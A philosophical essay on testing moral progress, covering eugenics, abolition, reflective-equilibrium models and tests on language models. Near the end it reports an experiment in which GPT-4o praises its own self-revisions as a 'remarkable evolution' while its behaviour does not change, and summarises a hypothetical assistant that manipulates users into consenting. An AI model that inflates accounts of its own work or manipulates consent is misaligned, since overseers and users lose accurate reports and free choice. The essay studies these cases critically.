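Officials put eugenics into practice. In 1927 the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution whom experts had labelled feeble-minded. Her foster family had sent her there after she became pregnant, and she later said that a relative of theirs had raped her. The judges believed that she, her mother and her baby were defective, though the baby later made her school's honour roll. Eight of the nine judges joined the decision, including Louis Brandeis, who a year later wrote his most famous defence of the right to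 be let alone. American states went on to sterilise more than 60,000 people. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000, and then murdered many of its disabled patients.

The Catholic Church opposed eugenics because it regarded everyone's life and fertility as sacred. Some geneticists doubted that eugenics would work. Reginald Punnett published a calculation in 1917 that can be reconstructed as follows. Suppose one person in 100 has a condition that appears only in people who inherit a faulty gene from both parents. Then about one in ten copies of the gene is faulty, and most of the faulty copies are in healthy people. If a government prevents every affected person from having children, the share of faulty copies falls from *q* to *q*/(1 + *q*) in each generation. Cutting the condition to one person in 1,000 would take 22 generations, or about 550 years, and cutting it to one in 10,000 would take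 90 generations.

No single gene causes what people then called feeble-mindedness, so even this was too hopeful. But bad genetics was only part of the problem, because even if Buck's condition had been hereditary, the state would still have operated on her without her consent.

Eugenicists also claimed that experience supported their views. In 1929 E. S. Gosney and Paul Popenoe published a study of some 6,000 sterilisations in California and reported that most of the patients they had questioned were satisfied. But institutions often made the operation a condition of release, so patients had good reason to say they were satisfied even if they were not.

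The sterilisation policy fails badly on Anderson's three questions. The people who designed it were not the people it applied to, and those it did apply to had almost no means of protest. Even Buck's own lawyer had served on the board of the institution that wanted to sterilise her, and he called no witnesses in her defence. The case is encouraging for Anderson's method mainly because anyone could have noticed all this in 1927, without knowing what would happen later.

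A eugenicist could have objected that people like Buck weren't competent to judge. Answering him with this method requires some view about who deserves a hearing. The same problem arises for animals, infants and future people, who can't petition anybody. The method works best when the people affected are able to speak but might not be allowed to.

### Whether our ancestors were solving problems

Ying Heng's doctoral thesis, *Moral change* (2024), argues that philosophers usually misread this kind of history as one in which our ancestors made progress by applying liberal values to moral problems. She objects that this "problem-solving conception" ignores conflicts between the values people live by. Under her alternative, the "dual character" conception, people who act on some values neglect or sacrifice others, which creates unexpected predicaments.

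Privacy fits her description best. Protecting people from cameras makes it harder to show how some of them live, and a rule that would have kept Riis from photographing his subjects might also have kept them in worse housing. Informed consent fits too. Patients gained control over their treatment, but some lost the comfort of leaving a terrible decision to someone else, and some families lost a role that mattered to them.

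Abolition fits less well, because it is hard to name a value worth keeping that people had to sacrifice to end slavery. Parliament treated the owners' property as such a value when it compensated them, but most people now think it should have compensated the enslaved people instead. Heng's point is stronger for the period after abolition. Abolitionists who thought of freedom as working for wages were unprepared for freed people who wanted to leave the estates. Some then described this independence as laziness and supported new ways of making the freed people work.

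Many of our ancestors were not applying liberal values when they opposed slavery or insisted on consent. Quakers and evangelicals did much of the campaigning for abolition, and many of them feared that God would punish the nation for its sins. The first judges to insist on consent cared about courage. If historians describe all these people as early liberals, they leave out their actual reasons, and we learn less about how people change their values.

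Her criticism applies more to Kitcher's theory, in which a moral code is judged by how well it deals with social conflict, than to Anderson's argument that freed people changed the meaning of freedom themselves instead of taking it from philosophers. Eugenics is the best example of the danger, because the reformers who promoted it saw themselves as solving problems and seldom asked what else they were giving up.

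But we can't use the dual character conception to decide which changes are worth what is lost. Every value makes some other value harder to follow on some occasion, so we still need to compare what people gained from informed consent with what they lost. The gains seem much larger, especially as patients can choose not to know.

### Choosing cases that turned out well

Philosophers who write about moral progress usually begin with a change they already admire and ask what caused it. Anderson calls the abolition of slavery "unequivocal moral progress" in the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview. Because almost everyone agrees, abolition is a poor test of a method meant to distinguish progress from mere change without relying on our present beliefs. If we studied only changes we admire and found protest and experiment in all of them, we still wouldn't know how often protest and experiment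 lead to changes we would regret.

We might try to avoid the problem by using criteria with no moral content. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) discuss several of these "formal" criteria in *Moral Progress*. One is whether people extend moral concern to more beings. Two others, from the philosopher Stan Godlovitch, are whether morality governs more of people's choices and whether its demands become stricter. Musschenga and Meynen think a great advantage of such criteria is that they are easy to apply.

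Eugenics seems to meet all three criteria. Eugenicists asked people to care about future generations, made having children a matter of public duty, and left much less room for personal preference. Unless eugenics was progress, then, these criteria are not enough. Musschenga and Meynen say that most judgements of progress rest on substantive moral standards, and this case shows why it is hard to judge progress without such standards.

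A better check is to apply Anderson's questions to a change whose merits are still disputed, such as American Prohibition. Women who could not vote in most states, and who had little protection from husbands who spent their wages on drink, built one of the largest protest movements of the nineteenth century. They petitioned, marched and knelt in prayer outside saloons. The country then tried banning the sale of alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Drinking fell, at least at first, but smuggling, gang violence and poisonous liquor followed, and voters ended the ban.

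Someone who looked only at how the movement arose might have predicted a lasting moral advance. Anderson could reply that experiments are meant to reveal mistakes, and that this one did. She could also say that the movement was itself biased, since many of its supporters looked down on Catholic immigrants and their saloons. Both replies are fair, but the second is risky. Almost every movement leaves somebody out, so if we look for the excluded group only when we dislike the result, we will always end up using the method to confirm our own view.

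History may not contain enough cases to settle the matter by counting. Brown, whose work the 80,000 Hours podcast discusses, argues that a persistent campaign to ban slavery began only once, in eighteenth-century Britain, though people in many civilisations had questioned slavery. He infers that abolition was not inevitable, because otherwise we would expect several independent movements. That seems reasonable, though once the British movement had spread, later ones could no longer be independent of it. If Brown is right, anyone studying what generally causes the abolition of slavery has only one independent case to work from.

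Researchers can avoid selecting only values that prevailed if they choose cases before the outcomes are known. Nickel mentions that many people accept close electronic monitoring in the office but not in their homes, and that the two attitudes conflict when they work from home. It isn't yet clear whether they will come to tolerate monitoring at home or start to resent it at the office.

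## Simulations of value revision and tests on language models

There are only a few independent historical cases of moral change, but a computer can simulate the revision of values thousands of times from different starting points. The simulation requires an exact description of how people revise their views, and philosophers have mostly tried to write one for a method called reflective equilibrium.

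### Fitting principles and judgements together

In reflective equilibrium, a person looks for principles that account for the judgements she already makes. When a principle and a judgement clash, she changes one of them, and she keeps adjusting both until they fit. Nelson Goodman described the idea for logic in the 1950s, and John Rawls later named it and applied it to justice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that judgements, whether general or particular, are views the person actually holds. Principles are proposed ways of representing those views.

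The method is popular but vague, and critics have doubted that anyone could state it consistently. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, answered them with a model that a computer can run. It starts with a fixed pool of sentences about a topic, including the opposite of each sentence, and a list of which sentences imply which. A person's commitments are the sentences she currently accepts. Her theory is a consistent set of principles from the same pool. Three measures determine how good her overall position is:

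- Account is how well the theory matches the commitments. Each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply costs 1, and each consequence of the theory that she hasn't accepted costs 0.3.
- Simplicity rewards a theory that implies a lot from few principles. Its cost is the number of principles after the first, divided by the number of sentences the theory implies.
- Faithfulness is how much of her starting position she has kept. Each starting commitment that she drops or reverses costs 1, but new commitments are free.

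For account and faithfulness, the model divides the penalty by the number of sentences in the pool, counting a sentence and its opposite as one. It then squares the results for account, simplicity and faithfulness and subtracts each square from 1. In their examples, Beisbart and colleagues give account 35 percent of the weight, simplicity 55 percent and faithfulness 10 percent.

### One revision by hand

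Suppose Tom starts with three judgements. He thinks he should tell Clare that her dialogue is wooden and his cousin Ben that his draft essay rambles. He thinks he should not tell Dora that her last chapter is dull, because her book is already in the shops.

The pool also contains two principles that he has not yet accepted or rejected. "Tell friends about every fault in their work" implies that he should tell all three, and "Never criticise a friend's work" implies that he should tell none of them. The pool therefore contains five sentences and their opposites.

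He first chooses a theory. Telling friends about every fault contradicts his judgement about Dora, which adds a penalty of 1. It also has two consequences he hasn't accepted, the principle itself and the rejection of its rival, which add 0.3 each. The total penalty is 1.6. Dividing it by 5 gives 0.32, so account is 1 − 0.32², or about 0.90.

| Theory | Account | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Weighted total |
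|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell friends about every fault | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| His three judgements, as separate principles | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Never criticise a friend's work | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

The first theory scores higher than any other he could build from these sentences, so he adopts it and then revises his commitments to suit it. He accepts the principle and rejects its rival, neither of which lowers his total, but he still has to decide about Dora. His total would be 0.986 if he kept his judgement about her, 0.995 if he had no view, and 0.996 if he decided to tell her.

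So Tom decides to tell Dora that her last chapter is dull. Another round changes nothing, so the process stops. He has reached what Beisbart and colleagues call a full equilibrium, in which his score is the best available and his theory implies all of his commitments and nothing else.

The result depends on the weights. Given this theory, Tom would have kept his judgement about Dora if faithfulness had counted for more than account. Beisbart and colleagues likewise say that the complaint that reflective equilibrium is too conservative may hold for some weights but not others. Their model also treats all commitments as equally firm, so Tom would have had to give up his judgement about Dora even if he had been surer of it than of anything else. They suggest giving firmer commitments more weight, which would be easy to add.

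### What a higher score means

Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls during the process. They call this epistemic progress. The process takes the best available option at each step, and there are only finitely many positions, so it must eventually stop.

This is progress by the model's measures, which give higher scores to views that fit together. Tocqueville's aristocrat could make the same progress. Suppose she approves of two executions after the tax protest but has a doubt about a third, and the only principles available to her are to execute every protester or to execute none. Her position has the same structure as Tom's, so in the model she would adopt the harsher principle and give up her doubt. Approving the third execution would raise her score from 0.986 to 0.996.

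The model doesn't always achieve coherence, either. Beisbart and colleagues ran it from 500 random starting points, using one set of seven sentences and one set of weights. In 95 percent of runs it ended at a best-scoring position, and about three-quarters of those were full equilibria. Freivogel and Cacean tested the original model and three variants under a much wider range of conditions in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (2024). They concluded that performance depends too much on the weights and the size of the pool to allow a general verdict.

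The chapter *Full RE States* reports that only 11.5 percent of the original model's best-scoring positions were full equilibria, and that the share fell as the pool grew. Another chapter, *Consistency*, reports that about half of the best-scoring positions reached from inconsistent commitments were still inconsistent. Commitments that started out consistent stayed consistent about 95 percent of the time.

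An appendix, *Trivial Endpoints*, identifies a flaw in the measure of simplicity. A theory with one principle gets the maximum score however little it implies, so "Tell Clare about her dialogue" is rated as simple and systematic as a principle covering all of Tom's friends.

### Whether different starting points converge

If people who began with very different values all ended up with the same ones, that might be a sign that they were learning something. But even a single set of starting values can lead to two different results. In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, the commitments support two incompatible principles equally well, so the computer chooses between them at random, and either choice leads to a full equilibrium.

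Later simulations with the same model used 13,000 random sets of seven sentences, with two random starting points for each. In 2,444 pairs, each starting point led to exactly one full equilibrium, but the two equilibria were the same in only about a quarter of those pairs. The process did reduce disagreement. Among pairs that reached full equilibria, the share with views that could all be true together rose from 7 percent at the start to 31 percent at the end.

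A further test, with 30 sets of sentences, started from every possible position. In every set, each sentence belonged to some full equilibrium and its opposite to another. So being in equilibrium can't show which of two opposed moral claims is right. This doesn't mean that a particular person could end up accepting any claim, because very few single starting points led to such a range of results.

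In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) used simulated agents to study people who meet cases one at a time. Each agent classifies cases with a rule, which consists of a typical case and a limit on how far others may differ from it. Some cases also come with an intuition. When the rule and the intuition disagree, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case or change the limit. Agents never reclassify a case, so their early choices restrict their later ones.

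Every agent in this model is sure to reach an equilibrium. But when ten agents started with different rules, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. Many are possible, since cases with only five features allow 128 nontrivial equilibria. More surprisingly, agents could diverge even when they began with the same rule and intuitions and saw the cases in the same order. Having more intuitions increased this divergence, because the agents could choose differently at every clash.

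Tom and an equally thoughtful friend might both start with the rule of telling people about every fault, and both feel that they should leave Dora alone. If Tom suppresses the feeling and his friend changes the rule, neither has misapplied the method. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked to one another would converge more reliably, but the agents in their model never talk. This is a serious omission in a model of moral learning, because other people's objections often unsettle an equilibrium.

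Convergence would also be weak evidence that the new values are better. Agents in these simulations come closer together when they share more at the start, so agreement among similar people may only reflect what they already had in common.

### A principle that is not in the pool

Tom's decision to tell Dora looks wrong. He made it because he had only two general principles to choose from. Suppose we add a third, "Tell friends about a fault if, and only if, they can still fix it", which implies all three of his original judgements. In the model, Tom then adopts this principle immediately, does not tell Dora, and ends with a perfect score of 1.

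Beisbart and colleagues assume that every relevant sentence is in the pool from the beginning, so their model can select a principle that Tom has never accepted but can't generate a new one. Baumgaertner and Lassiter let new cases arrive, but each combines features that the researchers have already chosen. Neither model can make an extension unless a programmer has first supplied the value, and how Tom finds that value is the hardest part of his learning to explain.

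Even when Tom adopts the rule about fixable faults, we can't tell from the model whether he cares about Clare's writing or only likes having tidy opinions.

Spizzirri (2026) makes a related argument in *The Specification Trap* about an AI assistant trained to get its users' consent, meaning their explicit approval. Over time, the assistant builds such a rapport with users that they approve things they would otherwise have refused. Spizzirri argues that this manipulated consent is a new moral category, which the original definition could not have included. The general point seems right, but the example is less new than he suggests. Courts have long set aside gifts made under the undue influence of someone the giver trusted, so a designer who knew some law might have foreseen the problem.

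### Language models trained on past centuries

Real people have invented new values and left writing from before and after. In *ProgressGym* (2024), an early attempt to use such writing, Tianyi Qiu and colleagues trained separate language models on texts from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They worried that AI systems would reinforce the values of their own time, including its moral mistakes, and wanted systems that could keep learning as people's values changed.

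The 18 historical models stand in for people of each period in three tasks:

1. In the following task, an AI system has to keep up with values as they change from one century to the next.
2. In the prediction task, it has to anticipate the next change from the earlier ones.
3. In the co-evolution task, it also influences the simulated people whose values it is learning, so it has to manage its own effect on them.

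Qiu and colleagues also provide some simple methods as a baseline, including ones that extrapolate from past changes.

The prediction task comes closest to testing for progress, but it measures only how well a system predicts changes in values. A system trained on everything written up to 1880 that predicted educated people would soon embrace eugenics would have been right about the next fifty years. A system that predicted growing respect for patients' consent would have scored worse, though most people now think that value was better. Accurate predictions are evidence of improvement only if later values are generally better, which the test would need to show.

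Nine centuries of historical text also provide only eight transitions from one century to the next, and a change that people made and regretted within the same century may not show up. Few villagers or slaves left any writing, so a model of the eighteenth century mostly reflects people who could write and whose work survived. The researchers made the historical models by training modern ones further on old texts, so the models may have kept some modern opinions.

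The co-evolution task raises a problem that the other two do not. If enough people consult a system that predicts how values will change, the predictions may themselves cause the change. The forecast would then be accurate, but its accuracy would not show whether the change was good.

### Language models that revise their own instructions

Tom both chose his new value and judges it an improvement. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, put language models in a similar position. He tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. Each began with an empty system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The model drafted new instructions, tried them out in conversations, and then adopted or rejected them. It repeated this until it either declared that it had finished or reached a limit, usually 20 rounds.

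In one condition, Stroganov told each model to create a better version of itself and left it to decide what "better" meant. In the others, he asked the model to make itself happier or gave it no goal. He ran every model three times in each condition, for a total of 54 runs.

The models differed widely in how often they accepted their own drafts. OpenAI's GPT-4o adopted 243 of its 252 drafts and declared its work finished in only one of nine runs. Stroganov let one run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rejected 63 of its 88 drafts and finished every run, usually within three rounds.

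GPT-4o's explanations were full of praise. It called the change from version 49 to version 50 a "remarkable evolution" in empathy and ethical innovation, but it had kept the same eight sections and mostly replaced adjectives and headings, such as "Enhanced" with "Unbounded". Anyone who relied on the explanations would have concluded that GPT-4o was improving continually, but Stroganov found no measurable change in its behaviour.

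Stroganov also designed a blind test to check whether the changes that models adopted were improvements. For each comparison, he took a question the model had used to test a new version and generated one answer with the old instructions and one with the new. A judge who did not know which was which saw the answers in both orders and chose the better one each time. Stroganov counted a preference only if the judge chose the same answer both times, and otherwise recorded the two as indistinguishable. He made 76 such comparisons across five of the models.

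This is a much better check than asking a model whether it has improved, but the judge was always the model that had made the change, with either its old instructions or none. If it can't tell the answers apart, they may be equally good, or it may be a poor judge. Stroganov also generated only one answer for each version, and a second might have been different.

The experiment bears on values only indirectly. Much of what the models changed was wording or style, while honesty, clarity and curiosity kept reappearing in their instructions. Stroganov notes that his evidence for this stability comes from the text of the instructions rather than the models' behavior. The tests also rarely challenged the models' values. When GPT-4o was trying to improve itself, 78 percent of its test conversations were routine requests for help and only 4 percent raised morally difficult cases, so they provided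 little evidence of whether a new value would help settle such cases.

Claude Opus 4.5's readiness to stop revising isn't evidence of good values either. It stopped when it found nothing to fix by its own tests, much as Tom stopped revising once he had decided to tell Dora about her last chapter. A model with bad values and easy tests could stop just as quickly.

GPT-4o's results are more useful as a warning about Tom's account of himself. Next month he might say he has moved beyond caring about Clare's growth to caring about her flourishing. If he then says the same things about her dialogue, she has no reason to think he has learned anything since the last draft.

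## What a convincing test would have to rule out

### Asking people who have tried both

The best-known way to judge between two alternatives is to ask people who have experienced both. John Stuart Mill used this test in *Utilitarianism* (1863) to explain how one pleasure can be better than another in kind as well as in amount. He counts one pleasure as more desirable than another if almost everyone who has experienced both decidedly prefers it, and not out of a sense of duty. If they disagree, he treats the majority's judgment as final.

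Mill meant the test to settle only which of two pleasures or ways of life is more satisfying, apart from their "moral attributes" and their consequences, though people sometimes claim more for it. If we use it to decide whether Tom should care about Clare's growth as a writer, we apply it to a question Mill left out.

Mill also required judges to still be able to enjoy both pleasures. Many people care about noble things when they are young and become lazy and selfish as they age, so they seem to know both sides and prefer the worse one. Mill replies that they lost the capacity for the higher pleasures before they gave them up. This could be true of a friend of Tom's who was honest for years, took up flattery, and no longer notices how false compliments harm people. But if we can disqualify judges whenever they choose the side we think is wrong, the test can only give the answer we wanted.

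To avoid this, we could check that judges understand both values before asking which one they prefer. Each judge could write two replies to Clare, one as a flatterer would and one as an honest friend would, and real flatterers and honest friends could try to tell which replies were written by an impostor. A judge who can pass as both understands both values, whichever one they prefer. The economist Bryan Caplan has proposed a similar check for political opinions, which he calls an ideological Turing test.

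Taylor objects on more basic grounds. He calls Mill's argument incoherent because it infers that some pleasures are higher merely because the judges prefer them. If a hundred people had tried both honesty and flattery and preferred flattery because it made dinner parties more fun, we would learn that flattery is pleasant, but not that it is worth caring about.

Mill's best reply is that only people who have experienced both alternatives can compare them, even when the question is which of two pains is sharper. That seems right about pains, but people who have lived by two values can also tell us what they came to notice, and others can check whether it is true and whether it matters. I would therefore give more weight to what these people noticed than to which value most of them prefer. If several of them say that flattered friends stopped asking for advice, that is worth investigating, even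 if most of them still enjoyed the flattery.

### Sour grapes

A person can know both values and still be wrong about why he prefers one. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster calls this an adaptive preference, because the fox has adjusted what he wants to what he can get. Such preferences are a problem for utilitarians who judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the fox away from the grapes does him no harm, even though he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them.

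Suppose Tom has tried to criticise his friends' novels and is bad at it. He can tell that something is wrong but never what, and his friends stop asking for his opinion. He comes to think that frank criticism is rather vulgar and that a true friend offers encouragement. He has lived by both values and sincerely prefers the second, so he seems to qualify as one of Mill's judges.

The best reply is that adapting to circumstances isn't always a mistake. Breakey observes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers on the subject would dismiss such preferences completely. A pianist who injures her hand and comes to love teaching isn't necessarily fooling herself. Elster himself distinguishes the fox's case from character planning, in which people know what they can't have and deliberately adjust their wants to fit.

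The difference is hard to define exactly. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) argues that Elster draws the line in several ways that don't coincide. Adaptation can't be bad just because it is unconscious, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry or sleepy either. Colburn proposes that an adaptive preference has an explanation that the person cannot be aware of. The fox couldn't go on thinking that the grapes were sour if he accepted that he thought so only because they were out of reach, but the pianist can say openly that she took up teaching because of her hand.

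This suggests two ways to check Tom's new value. We could tell him the unflattering explanation and see whether he still holds the value. Or we could have a good editor teach him to criticise a manuscript properly. If he then goes back to frank criticism with relief, calling it vulgar was probably sour grapes. If he doesn't, the value may be sound, though it may also have become a habit.

Adaptation could also explain why a series of changes looks orderly. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), a draft economics paper, considers sequences in which each step is an improvement by the preferences people have at the time. It proves that, under certain conditions, such sequences never form a cycle if preferences are adaptive. The paper presents this as good news for measuring welfare when tastes change. But it also means that people could keep approving of each change, and never return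 to where they began, merely because they adapt. This is another reason to treat the scarcity of cycles in the moral graph that Klingefjord and colleagues built as weak evidence that the new values are better.

### Being glad afterwards

People often do something because they expect to approve of it later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009), Elizabeth Harman is deciding whether to work on her paper or see a film. She knows she will be glad tomorrow if she works, so she concludes that she should, which seems sensible.

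Harman thinks it would be bad reasoning for a fourteen-year-old to conclude, in the same way, that she should have a baby now because she knows she would love the child and be glad it existed. Her later gladness would still be perfectly reasonable. A mother can reasonably prefer that her child exists even if she thinks her life would have gone better had she waited. But before the child exists, the girl isn't attached to it, so she doesn't yet have that reason for preferring that it exist.

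The girl would also be glad if she waited, because she would then love the child she had in her twenties. We also can't just ask which choice would make someone more glad. Harman imagines Mary, a mother of four who can only just cope and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. Mary would be passionately glad of the fifth child if she had it anyway, but only mildly glad to have been prudent if she didn't.

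Harman's example of joining the army reserves in peacetime is closest to Tom's situation. The person deciding is lazy, likes challenging authority, and doesn't mind either trait. In the reserves she would become tougher and more respectful, come to value these qualities, and be glad she had joined. Harman denies that this gives the person a good reason to join now, because her later approval would rest on values that joining gave her.

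L. A. Paul raised a related difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her example, you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so say it is wonderful and that no human could understand. You can't know what it is like until you become one, and then you will have a vampire's preferences. This is awkward for Mill, since everyone who has experienced both sides has already been through the change.

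Harman's own answer seems the best one. She thinks that being glad of a choice afterwards is usually a sign that it was a good one, because people are usually glad when things have gone better. But other facts can undermine this evidence, and a researcher can look for each of them. The gladness may be unreasonable, rest on misleading evidence, or come from love for a particular person or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. For example, someone who gave up meat and then married a woman from his vegetarian cooking class will be glad that he changed, whether or not eating meat is wrong.

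We should also interview people who considered the change and decided against it. Harman discusses the principle that you should do something if you would be glad to have done it and would regret not doing it. None of her examples refutes it, though she leaves open whether others might. If Tom's friends who still live by honesty and tact are as content as he is, his contentment is weak evidence for the change. If many of them say they wish they had learned ten years ago to think about a writer's growth, that is better evidence.

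### Indoctrination

Harman also mentions a drug that would warp a person's perceptions so that she made terrible choices and was delighted with them. A determined group can have a similar effect. Suppose Tom spends a month at a writers' retreat where the leader collects everyone's phones, praises those who denounce politeness, and has the others ignore anyone who expresses doubt. Tom comes home convinced that brutal candour is the highest form of love. He can explain fluently what was wrong with his old values, and he feels freer than ever before.

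Asking him to reflect on whether he endorses his new value may not help. Colburn retells an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman about a woman whose upbringing taught her to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient wants. If we trust her considered view, we will be trusting what her upbringing taught her, when her reluctance to wash the dishes may be the better guide.

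One could reply that all moral education starts with pressure from other people. When Tom was four, his parents taught him honesty by praising him when he told the truth and looking disappointed when he lied, and he was too young to object. If learning a value under pressure were enough to discredit it, he would have to give up honesty too.

I think this reply is correct and we should therefore pay more attention to what happened after the teaching. Tom's parents let him go to school, where he met skilled liars and people who thought honesty was overrated, and he still valued honesty. A fair check on the value taught at the retreat would include some months away from the group, a conversation with someone who had left it, and a plain account of how its leader worked. Some converts would still believe everything they were taught, so we need some evidence that doesn't depend on what converts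 say about themselves.

### Other ways to be misled

A value can also look better than it is because it fits the case that prompted it, since many different values would fit any one case. Suppose Tom concludes that a good friend mentions wooden dialogue but keeps quiet about talent. That fits Clare's case exactly, but it doesn't help Tom when his cousin Ben asks about a rambling essay or his aunt asks whether she should sing at the wedding.

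Another value might settle every case, but badly. If Tom always deferred to the most senior person in the room, he would never be stuck again, and he might well mistake his relief for a sign that he had become wiser.

Finally, a value might remove a conflict by making a person stop caring about the value it conflicted with. If Tom stops noticing when he hurts people, he will find it much easier to be frank, and a survey of how often he felt torn would show an improvement. The loss of something good doesn't show that a change was a mistake. Taylor thinks universal respect almost certainly comes with the loss of some goods that belonged to more closed ways of life. But someone has to count what is lost, and the person who has stopped caring about it is unlikely to.

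### A combined test

No single check deals with all of these problems, but we could combine several:

1. Tom writes his value down before he sees the test cases. Someone who hasn't read it chooses the cases, and leaves out Clare's.
2. We measure coverage, the share of previously unresolved cases that the new value settles.
3. We measure conservation, the share of verdicts Tom had already settled with confidence that the value leaves standing.
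4. We put a deliberately poor control value through the same steps.
5. We ask judges who understand both the old and the new values, including people who adopted the new one and later gave it up.
6. Half of the judges read a story in which someone moves from the old values to the new one, and half read an equally well-written story in which someone moves back.
7. People live by the new value for some months, and those who bear its costs record them.

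The first step guards against a value that fits only one case, and the third against a rule that settles every case, but badly. The sixth corrects a weakness of the moral graph survey, whose stories all made the change look good. The seventh adds some evidence that doesn't come from people who approve of their own change.

We also need to decide what counts as settling a case. If Tom alone applies a vague value, he can make it favour whatever he already wanted to do. It would be better to have several people apply it separately and count a case as settled only if most of them reach the same verdict. The required level of agreement has to be fairly high, because people can agree by chance. If five people choose between two options by tossing coins, at least four will agree 37.5 percent of the time, so a value with no content would seem to settle that share of cases. With ten people, at least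 nine would agree only about 2 percent of the time.

### The test with invented numbers

Suppose we give Tom 20 new cases about what to say to people. His old working set settles 12 of them and leaves 8 unresolved. We then test his proposed addition, "respect for the listener", against a control, "defer to the senior person". The figures are invented.

| Value | Unresolved cases it settles | Coverage | Old verdicts it overturns | Conservation |
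|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respect for the listener | 6 of 8 | 75% | 1 of 12 | 92% |
| Defer to the senior person | 8 of 8 | 100% | 5 of 12 | 58% |

If we tested only for coverage, we would choose deference. Testing only for conservation would be no better, because a value that never settled anything would never overturn anything and would score 100 percent.

Averaging the two scores would give respect 83 percent and deference 79 percent, which is uncomfortably close given that we picked deference because it was a bad value. If coverage had more than four-sevenths of the weight, deference would score higher. I would rather set a minimum conservation score before the test and examine any value that falls below it case by case, so that high coverage can't make up for low conservation.

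Twenty cases are also too few. Suppose the one verdict that respect overturns isn't among the five that deference overturns. Then only six cases distinguish the two values on conservation, and they split five to one. Six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly about 22 percent of the time. A serious test would need a few hundred cases, which is tedious but not difficult.

We ask 100 judges who understand both the old and new sets of values, and 60 of them favour adding respect for the listener. If each judge had tossed a coin, the chance of a split at least this wide, in either direction, would be about 0.057. Researchers usually want this figure, the two-sided *p*-value, to be below 0.05, so the result narrowly misses. One more vote in favour would lower it to about 0.035, but wouldn't make respect a better value, so we should report the split as well as whether it passed.

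The result also depends on which stories the judges read. Suppose 40 of the 50 judges who read about someone adopting respect favour it, compared with 20 of the 50 who read about someone giving it up. The total is still 60 of 100. But a study that used only the first story would have reported 80 percent support with a *p*-value of roughly 0.00002, and most of that apparent certainty would have come from the choice of story.

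Even a clear majority would show only that the judges agree, since they might all have read the same books or belong to a group that the value suits. The judges should therefore assess the control value, deference, as well. If 90 of them approved of deference after reading a touching story about an apprentice, we could not rely on their approval of respect.

Deference may be too easy a control, since most readers will recognize that it isn't a better value. Flattery presented as kindness would be a harder one. Eugenics would be harder still, because many thoughtful people once took it for an improvement, and a test that would have passed it in 1920 isn't strict enough.

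To test the values in practice, we could ask randomly chosen writing groups to follow one of them for six months. In the groups that practised deference, senior members would probably say that meetings went more smoothly than before. Junior members might write in their private records that they had thrown away good chapters because of bad advice. Anderson's concern about the bias of powerful people suggests that those who benefit from a rule shouldn't be the only ones to report its results.

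People may stop wanting what they think they can't have, like the fox with the grapes, and this can spoil this part of the test too. If the junior members have stopped expecting anyone to take their work seriously, they may sincerely report no losses. So we should ask what happened as well as how people feel about it. We can count how many stopped writing or bringing their work, even if they have persuaded themselves that they never really wanted to be writers.

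### When an old verdict should go

Under conservation, a new value scores higher the more it agrees with the old ones, but the old ones are sometimes wrong. John Newton was confident in his judgments about how to run a slave ship, and any decent value would have overturned most of them. By this measure, a value that led him to oppose slavery would have scored far worse than one that only led him to use thumbscrews a little less.

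Which verdicts are overturned therefore matters more than how many. Suppose respect overturns a verdict about Tom's father, who tells long stories at dinner and gets the dates wrong. Tom has always corrected him in front of the guests, because he thought that honesty required it and that he owed tact only to people outside the family. Respect for the listener implies that he should leave most of the dates uncorrected. When we ask the father, he says that he had been telling fewer stories. Overturning the verdict looks like an improvement, but the test counted it as a fault.

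Suppose one of the five verdicts that deference overturns is the old set's verdict that a nurse should speak up when she sees a senior surgeon preparing to operate on the wrong knee. Under deference, she should keep quiet. Almost anyone can tell, without a theory of moral progress, that the old verdict is better.

We still need a way to tell these reversals apart without simply consulting the new value. One way is to ask whether the old verdict relied on something the person can't defend once he notices it, as Taylor's transition arguments require. Tom never had a good reason to think he needn't be tactful at home. The nurse's verdict has no such weakness, because it depends on the patient having one bad knee and one good one. We can also ask whether the old verdict suited the person who held it. Tom enjoyed being right at dinner, whereas the nurse would have an easier time if she said nothing.

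These questions help most when a new value overturns only a few verdicts. If it overturns nearly all of them, too few may be left to judge it by, and we can't distinguish a great moral advance from a disaster by counting reversals. Defenders of a bad value can also excuse each reversal one at a time. Tom could make that harder by rating his confidence in each old verdict, and saying what would change his mind, before he sees what the new value implies.

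That wouldn't have helped with Newton, who might have rated his confidence very high. A better safeguard is to let the people affected supply some of the settled verdicts. The captives on his ship were confident that they should not be there. If their verdicts had counted alongside his, a value that condemned the trade would have kept many of them, while a value that only made the captain gentler would have overturned almost as many as it kept.
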